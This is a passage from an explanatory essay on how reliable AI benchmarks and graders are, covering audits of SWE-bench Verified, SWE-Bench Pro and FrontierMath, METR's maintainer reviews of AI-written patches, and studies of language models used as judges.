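Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. From the benchmark's 30 best submissions, they took 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests meant to check the fix. They had a model loosen the suspect requirement in each task, and kept the new tests only if these still rejected the unfixed code and accepted the original fix. With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. Because loosening any test lets more patches through, they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed those.

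If all the rescued patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound because some of those patches may be wrong in the part that the loosened tests no longer check. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its decisions are not a fully independent check on the flags.

These audits mostly looked for correct answers marked wrong, but weak tests can also pass wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues mention 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests still accepted wrong patches a year after the benchmark's release. Other researchers had a model write plausible wrong patches, then added tests to catch them. Aggarwal and Hu report that the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 submissions' patches that had passed the original tests, and that all 30 submissions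 changed rank. Researchers can only show that a test is weak by finding a wrong patch that passes it, so the number of weak tests they find depends on how hard they search.

Putting these results into the formula gives rough estimates of a and b. Aggarwal and Hu's figures imply that an average top-30 submission passes about 373 of the 500 tasks. If a fifth of those passes are false, 75 patches are wrong and 298 are correct. If 45 correct patches failed (the median gain from loosening the tests), the submission actually solved 343 tasks. That makes b about 13%, because 45 of the 343 correct patches failed, and a about 48%, because 75 of the 157 wrong patches passed.

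Both inputs could be too high, since loosened tests may be too lenient and strengthened ones too strict, and the two studies may not have used the same 30 submissions. With these inputs, the average reported score would be 75% and the true one 69%. The gap is surprisingly small because most of the undeserved passes and undeserved fails cancel out. They may not cancel equally for every submission, so the ranking could be unreliable even if the average is roughly right.

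### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, after a second audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

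An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined each task | AI agents, in several independent passes, with access to the code | Five experienced software engineers |
| Who decided | A researcher, after reading the agents' summaries | The engineers, who passed disagreements on for further review |
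| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
| Tasks where weak tests were the main flaw | 4.1% of 731 | 9.4% of 731 |

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Overly strict tests require a particular implementation. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. These three flaws cause false fails. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue, where the description specified one space and the hidden test required two, so a system that followed the instructions would fail.

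The engineers were stricter than the agents and more often found several flaws in the same task. Their judgements overlapped with 74% of the flaw categories the agents had assigned. The two groups differed most over weak tests, which the engineers saw as the main problem more than twice as often as the agents did. To notice a weak test, a reviewer has to think of something the test does not check, as the maintainer did when she counted her customers.

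The engineers' figure is only partly independent of the agents'. Each engineer first formed a view from the task description, the tests and the original fix, but could then consult the pipeline's analysis. The engineers also reviewed only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so no human reviewed the other 445. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that wrongly passes a patch leaves no failure to investigate. OpenAI's overall estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken may therefore be too low, especially for false passes.

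Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks for overspecified tests alone. But the researchers had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so nobody knows how many of those flags are wrong.

These figures all count faulty tasks, but Datacurve, a startup, tried to count wrong verdicts. In May 2026 it released its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and compared its grader with that of SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for about 900 trials per benchmark. A model judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, the tests accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of cases and rejected a correct one in 24.0%. On DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

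The 8.5% and 24.0% are almost certainly shares of all trials, because they add up to 32.5% and VentureBeat reports an overall error rate of 32% of trials. The article's wording suggests instead that the tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24.0% of the correct ones, which would make the two figures a and b. But in that case the overall error rate would lie between them and could not exceed 24%.

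On that reading, the reported pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro is 15.5 points lower than the share of patches the judge considered correct. The error rates in the formula are also higher than 24% and 8.5%, because b is a share of only the correct patches and a is a share of only the incorrect ones. If 60% of the patches were correct, for example, b would be 0.24 / 0.60 = 40% and a would be 0.085 / 0.40 = 21%.

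Datacurve has an interest in the result, since it was promoting DeepSWE, a rival to the benchmark it criticised. It publishes DeepSWE openly with its grading code and doesn't appear to sell it. Its business is training data, as one of its engineers explained in a conference talk, *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026). The write-up of the talk adds that Datacurve's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge. That is not the same as an error rate, since the judge may have been wrong in some of the 24%.

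The contrast between the benchmarks is more convincing than either set of figures alone, because the same method produced both sets. A plausible explanation is that SWE-Bench Pro reuses tests that developers wrote to check their own changes, while DeepSWE's contributors write new tasks, with tests meant to check what the program does regardless of how its internal functions are named.

An outsider soon found problems in DeepSWE too. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each of the 113 reference solutions through the tests that came with it, which cost less than a dollar. All 113 failed on the first run because Kim had not installed a required piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone.

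Kim could not tell whether those four tasks were broken, whether their tests gave inconsistent results, or whether the software environment had changed since the release. Datacurve's check of 30 tasks could have missed them, since a random sample of 30 would miss all four about 29% of the time. Datacurve soon released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which corrected for some changes in the software the tests depend on and removed tests with unstable results. It also changed how the agents work and how the grader receives their patches. Most scores moved by a few points, but one configuration of Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

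Some evaluators leave out tasks with such problems. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it drops 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some of their tests need network access, for instance. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for an earlier Claude model. Scores side by side in a table may therefore come from slightly different sets of tasks.

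### Wrong answers in a mathematics test

A mathematical answer is often a single number, so checking it avoids a problem with checking patches, which can differ in style and still be correct. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The system being tested submits a short program that produces its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the recorded one. If the recorded answer is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly fails every time.

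A wrong answer in the key rarely causes a false pass, because the system would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. The false-pass rate a therefore stays near zero, and the false-fail rate b is roughly the share of problems with a wrong key. If that share is 20%, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores 80%.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but held back the corrected scores until people had completed a thorough review. The new version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, for a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

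Some of the errors may be misprints or missing conditions in the problems, and correcting these may leave the answers unchanged, so the share of recorded answers that were wrong may be below 42%. If all 147 errors had made correct answers fail, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored at most 58%. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account by the digital agency Digital Applied, scores rose on the corrected version while the rankings stayed broadly the same. The formula predicts this when the errors affect every system about equally.

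Humans had reviewed the problems before. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it reported that a second review had found that about one problem in 20 needed correction, far below 42%. To be sure of an answer, a reviewer may have to solve the problem, which can take a specialist hours or days, so it is tempting to check the author's solution for mistakes instead. An AI system that can solve many of the problems gives the reviewer a second answer to compare with the author's.

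Even a published problem can keep an error for a long time. In the critique *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader describes finding that the benchmark's first public example made no sense as stated. Apparently nobody had reported it before. The problem's author agreed that one formula was nonsense and corrected it.

In the FrontierMath review, AI systems did much of the searching and people made the final decisions, although Epoch AI didn't name them in either of its notices. A researcher also made the final decisions in OpenAI's agent-assisted review of SWE-Bench Pro.

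### Is the test wrong or the answer?

When a response fails, people tend to blame the system that wrote it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes building a set of tests for AI systems that reconstruct old software. The researchers found 28 defects in their own graders. Of these, 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. In all but one case, they first blamed the model.

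They caught some of the defects by running the reference program through the grader, much as Kim did. This reveals a threshold that even the reference can't reach, but not a test that accepts only the reference. To find such tests, the researchers compared several programs that models had written separately. If the programs' outputs match one another but not the answer key, the key should be rechecked, though it may still be right because the models may have made the same mistake.

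Another way to check whether a test is faulty is to write a patch that proves it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this rule to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding systems. Two AI models review the tests, and a claim that a test is too strict counts only if one of them writes a patch that follows the task description but fails the test. To claim that a test is too weak, they must show a patch that passes and an example on which that patch goes wrong.

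Running the code proves that the test rejects the patch, but the models in this audit still have to judge whether the patch was a reasonable way to do the task. Repairing the tasks was harder than finding fault with them. The researchers added the missing requirement to the description, then checked that the new description didn't give away the solution and that the repaired task passed the audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

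Formal verification can sometimes show that a benchmark task is faulty without relying on anyone's judgement. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents write software and prove that it meets a formal specification. Some specifications contradict themselves or ask for something that no program can do, and such errors can survive both automatic checks and human review. An agent that finds such an error can submit a proof that the specification is impossible to satisfy, and if the proof checker accepts it, the benchmark is at fault.

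No such proof exists for a specification that can be satisfied but doesn't match the intended problem, like the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture. Epoch AI faces this risk with a newer set of 68 open problems that it grades by checking proofs in Lean. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, an AI system translated 18 of the problem statements into Lean. The translations have passed a first review, but Epoch AI's staff say that they are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

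## What does a mechanical grader leave unmeasured?

Even if every test and answer key were correct, a mechanical grader would not measure everything a maintainer cares about. The tests would pass exactly those patches that do what the task description asks, but she might still refuse many of them because the code is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or comes without documentation.

METR has twice tried to find out how much difference this makes, by having people review patches that tests had already graded.

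### Passing the tests and getting merged

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a small trial with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged none of them ready to merge into the project's code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of those four still got the core function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

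Four patches are too few to support a general conclusion, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. In March 2026, METR published a much larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects in that benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in an ordinary review. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before. They knew that they were reviewing both human and AI patches, but not which were which.

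Hiding a patch's source from reviewers matters because some maintainers object to AI-written code as such. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers who marked contributions as AI slop refused to review AI-written code on principle, and others gave no reason except that the contribution looked AI-generated. The blinding in METR's study was imperfect, since a reviewer might recognise an AI model's style or remember an old patch.

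The study divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. After the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. Those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

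The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. In that case, the formula from the previous section becomes q = 0.68p, and dividing by 0.68 recovers p. But tired or hurried maintainers presumably accept some bad patches too. If they accept one bad patch in ten, the true share of good patches is (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 22%, and the gap grows to 36 points.

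Other uncertainties could make the gap smaller, though together they don't seem enough to close it. The study had only 47 human patches, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The study also counts nearly every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. If the tests reject more good patches than the study's small check found, as OpenAI's audit suggests, the maintainers' figure is too low.

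### Why the maintainers said no

Some rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Better tests could have caught those. The rest were mostly rejected for poor code quality, for example because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. SWE-bench Verified isn't designed to measure code quality.

Test scores alone would not have shown the differences in code quality between three of the models. Of the reviewed patches that passed the tests, 60 came from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

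The models' scores were still roughly half of what the tests suggested when the researchers used a more lenient rule, to allow for the possibility that maintainers were rejecting good work over minor flaws. The maintainers had also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and this rule accepted any patch rated at 80% or more. About 85% of the human patches met it.

The study also converts both sets of verdicts into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

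Evidence about the rate of progress is weaker. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When only models that were the best available at their release are counted, the difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, concluded from the maintainers' verdicts that models had not improved at programming for over a year. One objection is that this result depends on which models were tested, and five models are too few to establish that progress was slow or had stopped.

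METR doesn't claim that the models are fundamentally unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise and resubmit when asked for changes. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. But the study does show that a 60% test score doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues on its own.

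### What maintainers miss

The 68% is also a reason to be careful about treating maintainers as the standard. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so whether a patch is accepted seems to depend a good deal on how strict the reviewer is about the last 10%.

Maintainers also accept things they shouldn't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely errors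 and poor style. Timing the program or running Pylint would have checked speed and code warnings more reliably than the maintainers did.

An evaluator also can't simply use a project's past decisions as the answer key. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the discussions of 306 rejected AI fixes. Of these, 17.3% had been inactive for a long time, and 5.9% had been superseded by another change. An answer key based on past decisions would count fixes as failures even when nobody had found fault with them.

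A mechanical rule can check some of what ordinary tests leave out. For instance, all four passing patches in METR's first trial lacked adequate tests, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks the tests an agent writes by running them on the working code, then again after replacing the relevant part with a stub that does nothing. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second. A model judge also assesses whether the new tests are in the right place and follow the project's conventions, but these assessments don't count towards the final score.

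Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down more of the maintainers' standard. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks with "blocker" criteria, which fail a patch for any one fault that would make a maintainer refuse it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page explains that grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric that covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. Cognition claims a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though it is promoting its own benchmark.

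Each task took 40 hours of work. If a maintainer needs 20 minutes to review a patch, that work saves time only after 120 responses to the task. The rubric can include only faults that somebody thought of.

### Tasks that never enter the test

Someone who reads the responses can notice a missing criterion, as the maintainer of the invoicing program did. A missing task is harder to notice because there are no responses to read. An evaluation that accepts only answers a machine can check excludes any work that doesn't produce such answers, so no system is tested on that work.

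The well-known benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 2,500 very hard questions from over a hundred subjects. About 24% are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short answer that has to match the recorded one. A language model compares the answers, so that a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count, but its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

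The organisers prohibited open-ended questions. They instructed reviewers to give zero points to questions such as "Give a proof of..." or "Explain why...", because nobody could grade them properly. Questions about what is ethical also got zero.

The subjects still range widely, from philosophy and law to poetry and classical ballet, but the format limits which parts of each can be included. One sample question is to identify the closed syllables in a verse from the Psalms, given in Hebrew. A Hebrew scholar might also have to defend one translation of that verse against another, but a question that called for such a defense could not pass the review.

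In mathematics, the questions can ask for a number or a formula but not for a proof, and proofs make up most of what mathematicians publish. This affects a lot of the test, since *ReThinker* (2026) counts 45% of the text-only questions as mathematics. That share reflects the organisers' choice to emphasise mathematics, not the format. A system can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change a question when they saw this happen, for example by adding answer choices.

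The format also changes some of the questions that remain. When researchers couldn't turn a problem at the edge of their field into one with a single definite answer, they sometimes made it a multiple-choice question in which the model picks the most plausible explanation, which is easier than coming up with one.

Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not on its own suggest that a system can do research. People go wrong when they use the score as a measure of academic ability in general.

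A little algebra shows the size of the error. Let g be the share of a job that a machine can grade, s the system's success rate on that share and u its success rate on the rest. The true success rate is gs + (1 − g)u, but the benchmark reports s, so it is off by

s − [gs + (1 − g)u] = (1 − g)(s − u)

Suppose a machine can grade 60% of a job, and a system succeeds on 90% of that part but only 50% of the rest. The benchmark score will be 90%, but the success rate on the whole job is 74%. Adding more tasks of the kind a machine can grade wouldn't remove this 16-point error. Correcting it requires an estimate of the success rate on the ungraded part, which has to come from some other kind of grading.

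METR gives a reason to expect u to be lower than s. Developers now train many models with rewards that a program computes, so the models get more practice on work that a program can check. u could still be higher than s, in which case the benchmark would be too pessimistic. METR's own trial studied what tests miss, but its tasks were selected for having good tests, so it can leave out work for which nobody wrote tests. METR also warns that such tasks may be more clearly defined than ordinary software work.

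### Finding out what matters while grading

Suppose we had asked the maintainer of the invoicing program, before she saw any patches, to list everything a good fix must do. She would probably have written that the export must not crash and that the file must open in a spreadsheet. She might not have thought to add that no customer may disappear. She learned she needed this criterion only when she looked at the exported file.

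*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade responses but also work out their criteria by grading. Nine practitioners with experience building products on language models took part in the study. Most of them worked on the same task, in which a model had to identify and describe up to three well-known entities, such as people or organisations, in each of 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some responses as good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that agree with those marks.

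Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad response, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, the instructions told the model not to extract hashtags, but participants disagreed about what it should do with "#Nike". One didn't want Nike in the list at all, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. Both got the same code, which checked the output for a hash sign and so matched only what the second participant wanted. Two participants had graded some responses before choosing criteria, but people still kept refining their criteria as they went on.

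A rule fixed before anyone reads the responses can't include what people learn by reading them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because people's criteria depended on the particular responses they saw. A new model may make new kinds of mistakes and prompt new criteria.

The evidence is thin because only nine volunteers took part, each used the same tool for at most 40 minutes, and nearly all of them worked on the same easy task. The basic finding is still believable, and most people who have marked a stack of essays will recognise it.

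It is less clear whether the changes were improvements. Two participants began by failing any response that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often responses broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The original rule may have been too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. If they then graded a second model that always followed the original rule, the relaxed rule would hide that model's advantage.

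### When to freeze the rule

Scores also can't be compared if the rule changes during grading. An evaluator might grade 50 patches from system A with the two invoicing tests, then notice the missing customers and add a row count before grading 50 patches from system B. If 30 of each system's patches pass the original tests and ten of those 30 lose customers, system A scores 60% and system B scores 40%, although they are equally good. An evaluator who prefers system A could make such a change on purpose.

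Sticking to an outdated rule keeps grades comparable but makes them a worse record of what the person grading thinks. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues twice marked a response as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

Whether the grading criteria should change or stay fixed depends on what the score is for. While people are still designing an evaluation, or exploring what a new system gets wrong, they should let the criteria change, since no comparison depends on them yet. When they will use the score to rank systems, track progress over time or decide whether a system meets a fixed threshold, they should apply the same rule to every response.

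An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both by first grading a trial batch that doesn't count toward the final score. The batch should include responses from several systems, or the rule will be fitted to the faults of one. The evaluator then stops changing the rule, grades everything with it, and writes down any new criterion for the next version.

The evaluator should change the grading rule only after discovering a problem so serious that the score would mislead whoever relies on it. For example, if half of the passing patches delete customer records, the score is misleading even though the tests treated every system alike. The evaluator should then change the rule openly and regrade every stored response from every system, which may take only minutes with a mechanical grader.

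Benchmarks that publish numbered versions already work somewhat like this. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter criteria and larger tasks, and reports six models' scores on both versions. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% but it stayed first, while SWE-2's fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, taking it from third to last. Someone who saw only SWE-2's old score and Opus 5.5's new one would have ranked them the wrong way round. Because the tasks and criteria changed together, it's impossible to tell from the published scores how much of SWE-2's fall came from the stricter criteria.

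## How well can a language model take the human grader's place?

A model judge can check a patch for the verbose code and ignored conventions that METR's maintainers objected to. It can also grade an argued translation or a piece of medical advice. To test whether it grades well enough to replace a person, researchers have both the judge and people grade the same responses, then compare the verdicts.

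### How much agreement is enough?

Suppose a model judge gives the same verdict as a maintainer on 75% of patches. If two maintainers agree on 95%, the judge is a poor substitute. If they agree on only 72%, the judge agrees with a maintainer about as often as another maintainer would.

Many studies leave out the second figure and report only how often the judge matches the majority of the human graders. But individual people also depart from the majority, as Omar, Dror and colleagues point out in *AltRA-Test* (2026). No person would score 100%, and how close a person could get varies by task.

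A judge model's rate of agreement with humans can be misleading on its own, as results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, show. When GPT-4o had to choose which of 16 relationships held between two words, it matched the most common human answer only 38% of the time. When it compared two chatbot conversations, it matched the most common answer 68% of the time. But pairs of people agreed on only 33% of the word relationships and 66% of the conversations. When researchers tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for a human grader, it passed the test for word relationships and failed the one for conversations.

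Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that when people's labels are very uncertain, as they are when graders often disagree, a judge's correlation with them can look artificially high. They also found that studies using the same human ratings had asked their judges different questions. For SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, people had scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. One later study had its judge score summaries one at a time from 1 to 3, and another wrongly described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

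### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents the test that GPT-4o passed and failed. The test measures whether the judge resembles a group of human graders about as closely as a member of the group does. It needs at least three people who have graded the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough.

Suppose three maintainers, Ana, Ben and Carla, and a model judge have each passed or failed the same 100 patches. The test leaves out Ana and counts, for each patch, how many of the other two maintainers agree with the judge and how many agree with Ana. Say the counts are equal on 70 patches, higher for the judge on 12, and higher for Ana on 18. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Ana on 82% of the patches, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 88%.

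The judge is six points behind, but it costs much less, so the test allows it a margin, written ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained graders and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The judge beats Ana if a statistical test shows that its true shortfall is smaller than ε:

t = (0.06 − 0.20) / 0.055 ≈ −2.6

The 0.055 is the standard error of the six-point difference. A t value this low would arise less than 1% of the time if the judge's true shortfall were 20 points, so the judge counts as beating Ana even though she agreed with her colleagues more often. With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, t would be about −0.7 and the judge would not beat her.

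The test then repeats this with Ben left out, and again with Carla left out, and corrects for having run three comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

Passing the test means that the judge can replace one more member of the same group at a saving, not that its grades are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels such as pass and fail, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. If Ben and Carla pass the patch that drops three customers, and Ana fails it because she counted the rows, a judge that passes the patch scores better on it than Ana does.

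They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. This count is generous, because a researcher normally picks one judge beforehand. With plain instructions and no examples, models passed in 25 of 56 model-dataset pairs in the published results. Adding four graded examples to the prompt helped most judges, and two then passed on SummEval, where none had before.

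A model's success depended on the question, even within one dataset. All the models that could read images passed on the colours of skin lesions, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When grading emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity and every model failed on four of the other nine aspects. A developer who tested a judge only on the overall score could miss these differences.

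### Medical advice in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared language models with physicians as graders of answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The study used 524 questions, each with responses from up to five language models and a local clinician, about 3,000 responses in total. Six physicians from a district hospital scored the responses from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and likelihood of harm. Two physicians scored each response separately, then met with a supervising colleague to settle any difference of more than one point.

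Five models graded the same responses with the same criteria and four examples of the physicians' scores. A model matched the physicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching them on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched them on three, GPT-5 on one or two (the paper gives both figures), Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

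Harsh and lenient judges might cancel each other out, so the researchers also combined the judges' scores. The best combination matched on five criteria, just one more than Claude alone, even though they had chosen its weights to fit the physicians' scores.

The judges failed most clearly at detecting demographic bias. The physicians saw some bias in the responses, such as by gender or ethnicity, while the judges gave almost every response a perfect mark. The judges didn't have this problem when grading whether a response showed an understanding of the local context, so ignorance of Rwanda alone doesn't explain the failure.

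Grading a response in Kinyarwanda, the local language, cost about 12 cents with Claude and $9.17 with a physician, or about 75 times as much. Even a careful evaluator might accept some loss of quality at Claude's price, for example to screen out grossly unsuitable models before physicians review the rest. Williams and colleagues suggest that use, but consider it premature to phase out the experts.

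The physicians' odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great when a fellow clinician had written the response. The study treats this as bias, but clinicians who know Rwandan clinics may also have given better advice. Length influenced Gemini and Claude much more than it did the physicians and GPT-5. For each standard step in length, the odds of a higher score rose 3.4-fold with Gemini, 2.6-fold with Claude, and 1.2-fold with the physicians and GPT-5.

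Other medical studies are more encouraging. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* had models grade summaries of patients' records, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with human evaluators, where 1 is perfect agreement. A grader can check a summary against the record but has no such source for checking advice to a village health worker. For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, doctors wrote separate criteria for each case, such as naming a particular drug and dose. The judge only decides whether the response meets them, whereas the judges in the Rwandan study had to decide for themselves what "important information" meant in each case. According to Williams and colleagues, the HealthBench team found that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria it examined.

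### What a rubric can replace

If a good rubric contains most of the expertise, a cheap judge may be enough to apply it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, tested several ways of giving a rubric to a judge. It used four sets of responses that experts had already scored: school essays, answers about biology, attempts to order DNA through a company's software, and replies to harmful requests. It measured each judge's average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale.

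Giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt worked best overall. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1 was off by 10% of the scale with this method, compared with 24% when the rubric was split into many weighted parts and 44% when a model first rewrote the rubric in more detail.

RAND then compared the GPT-4.1 judge with non-experts. On the essays, the judge was off by 13% and three administrative assistants by 16%, a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, the judge was off by 12% and three research assistants with at most introductory biology by 19%. Most of that gap disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders, and the rest could have been chance. The judge cost less than a thousandth as much.

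This supports using a judge in place of untrained graders but not in place of the experts, because RAND treated the experts' scores as correct and didn't report how far another expert's scores would have been from them.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, varied the judge instead. A strong model extracted questions and scoring rubrics from Taiwanese national examinations. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then each answered 24 open-ended questions at three levels of reasoning effort, and these six combinations of model and effort graded all the answers. They also gave an empty answer sheet zero every time and a sheet of official answers 99% of the marks on average.

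Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges scoring particular answers differently. More reasoning effort in answering raised Luna's marks by 14 percentage points, but more effort in judging changed the marks by less than one point. The stronger, more expensive judges that Lin added gave practically the same scores.

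Lin removed parts of the rubric and regraded the answers to twelve questions to see which parts mattered. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. The judges' reliability went from 0.88 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer too cut reliability to 0.63 and raised scores by about seven points. The judges could still separate good and bad answers to a mathematics question, presumably because they could work out the solution themselves. On questions they could only check against the official answer, the spread between answers' scores fell to about a third.

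The judge's ability mattered little because it already had the right answer. That helps with examinations, but there is no official answer to whether a patch is readable. The experiment also had no human marker, so it can't show that an examiner would have given the same scores. Each answer behind the 95.6% is one system's response to one question, so part of that figure may come from differences in difficulty between questions, which make it easy for judges to look consistent.

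### What agreement among judges shows

Model judges, like people, can agree because they make the same mistakes. If two judges agree on 95% of pass-or-fail verdicts, each could be right about 97% of the time and make its few mistakes independently, or each could be right only 80% of the time, with nearly all of their mistakes on the same responses.

In Rwanda, the judges agreed almost perfectly about demographic bias, but by the physicians' standard they were all wrong. Across all the criteria, the average kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two physicians and only 0.22 between a judge and a physician. Much of the judges' agreement therefore came from something other than the physicians' standard. When a judge graded the same responses again, the kappa between its two sets of grades was about 0.90.

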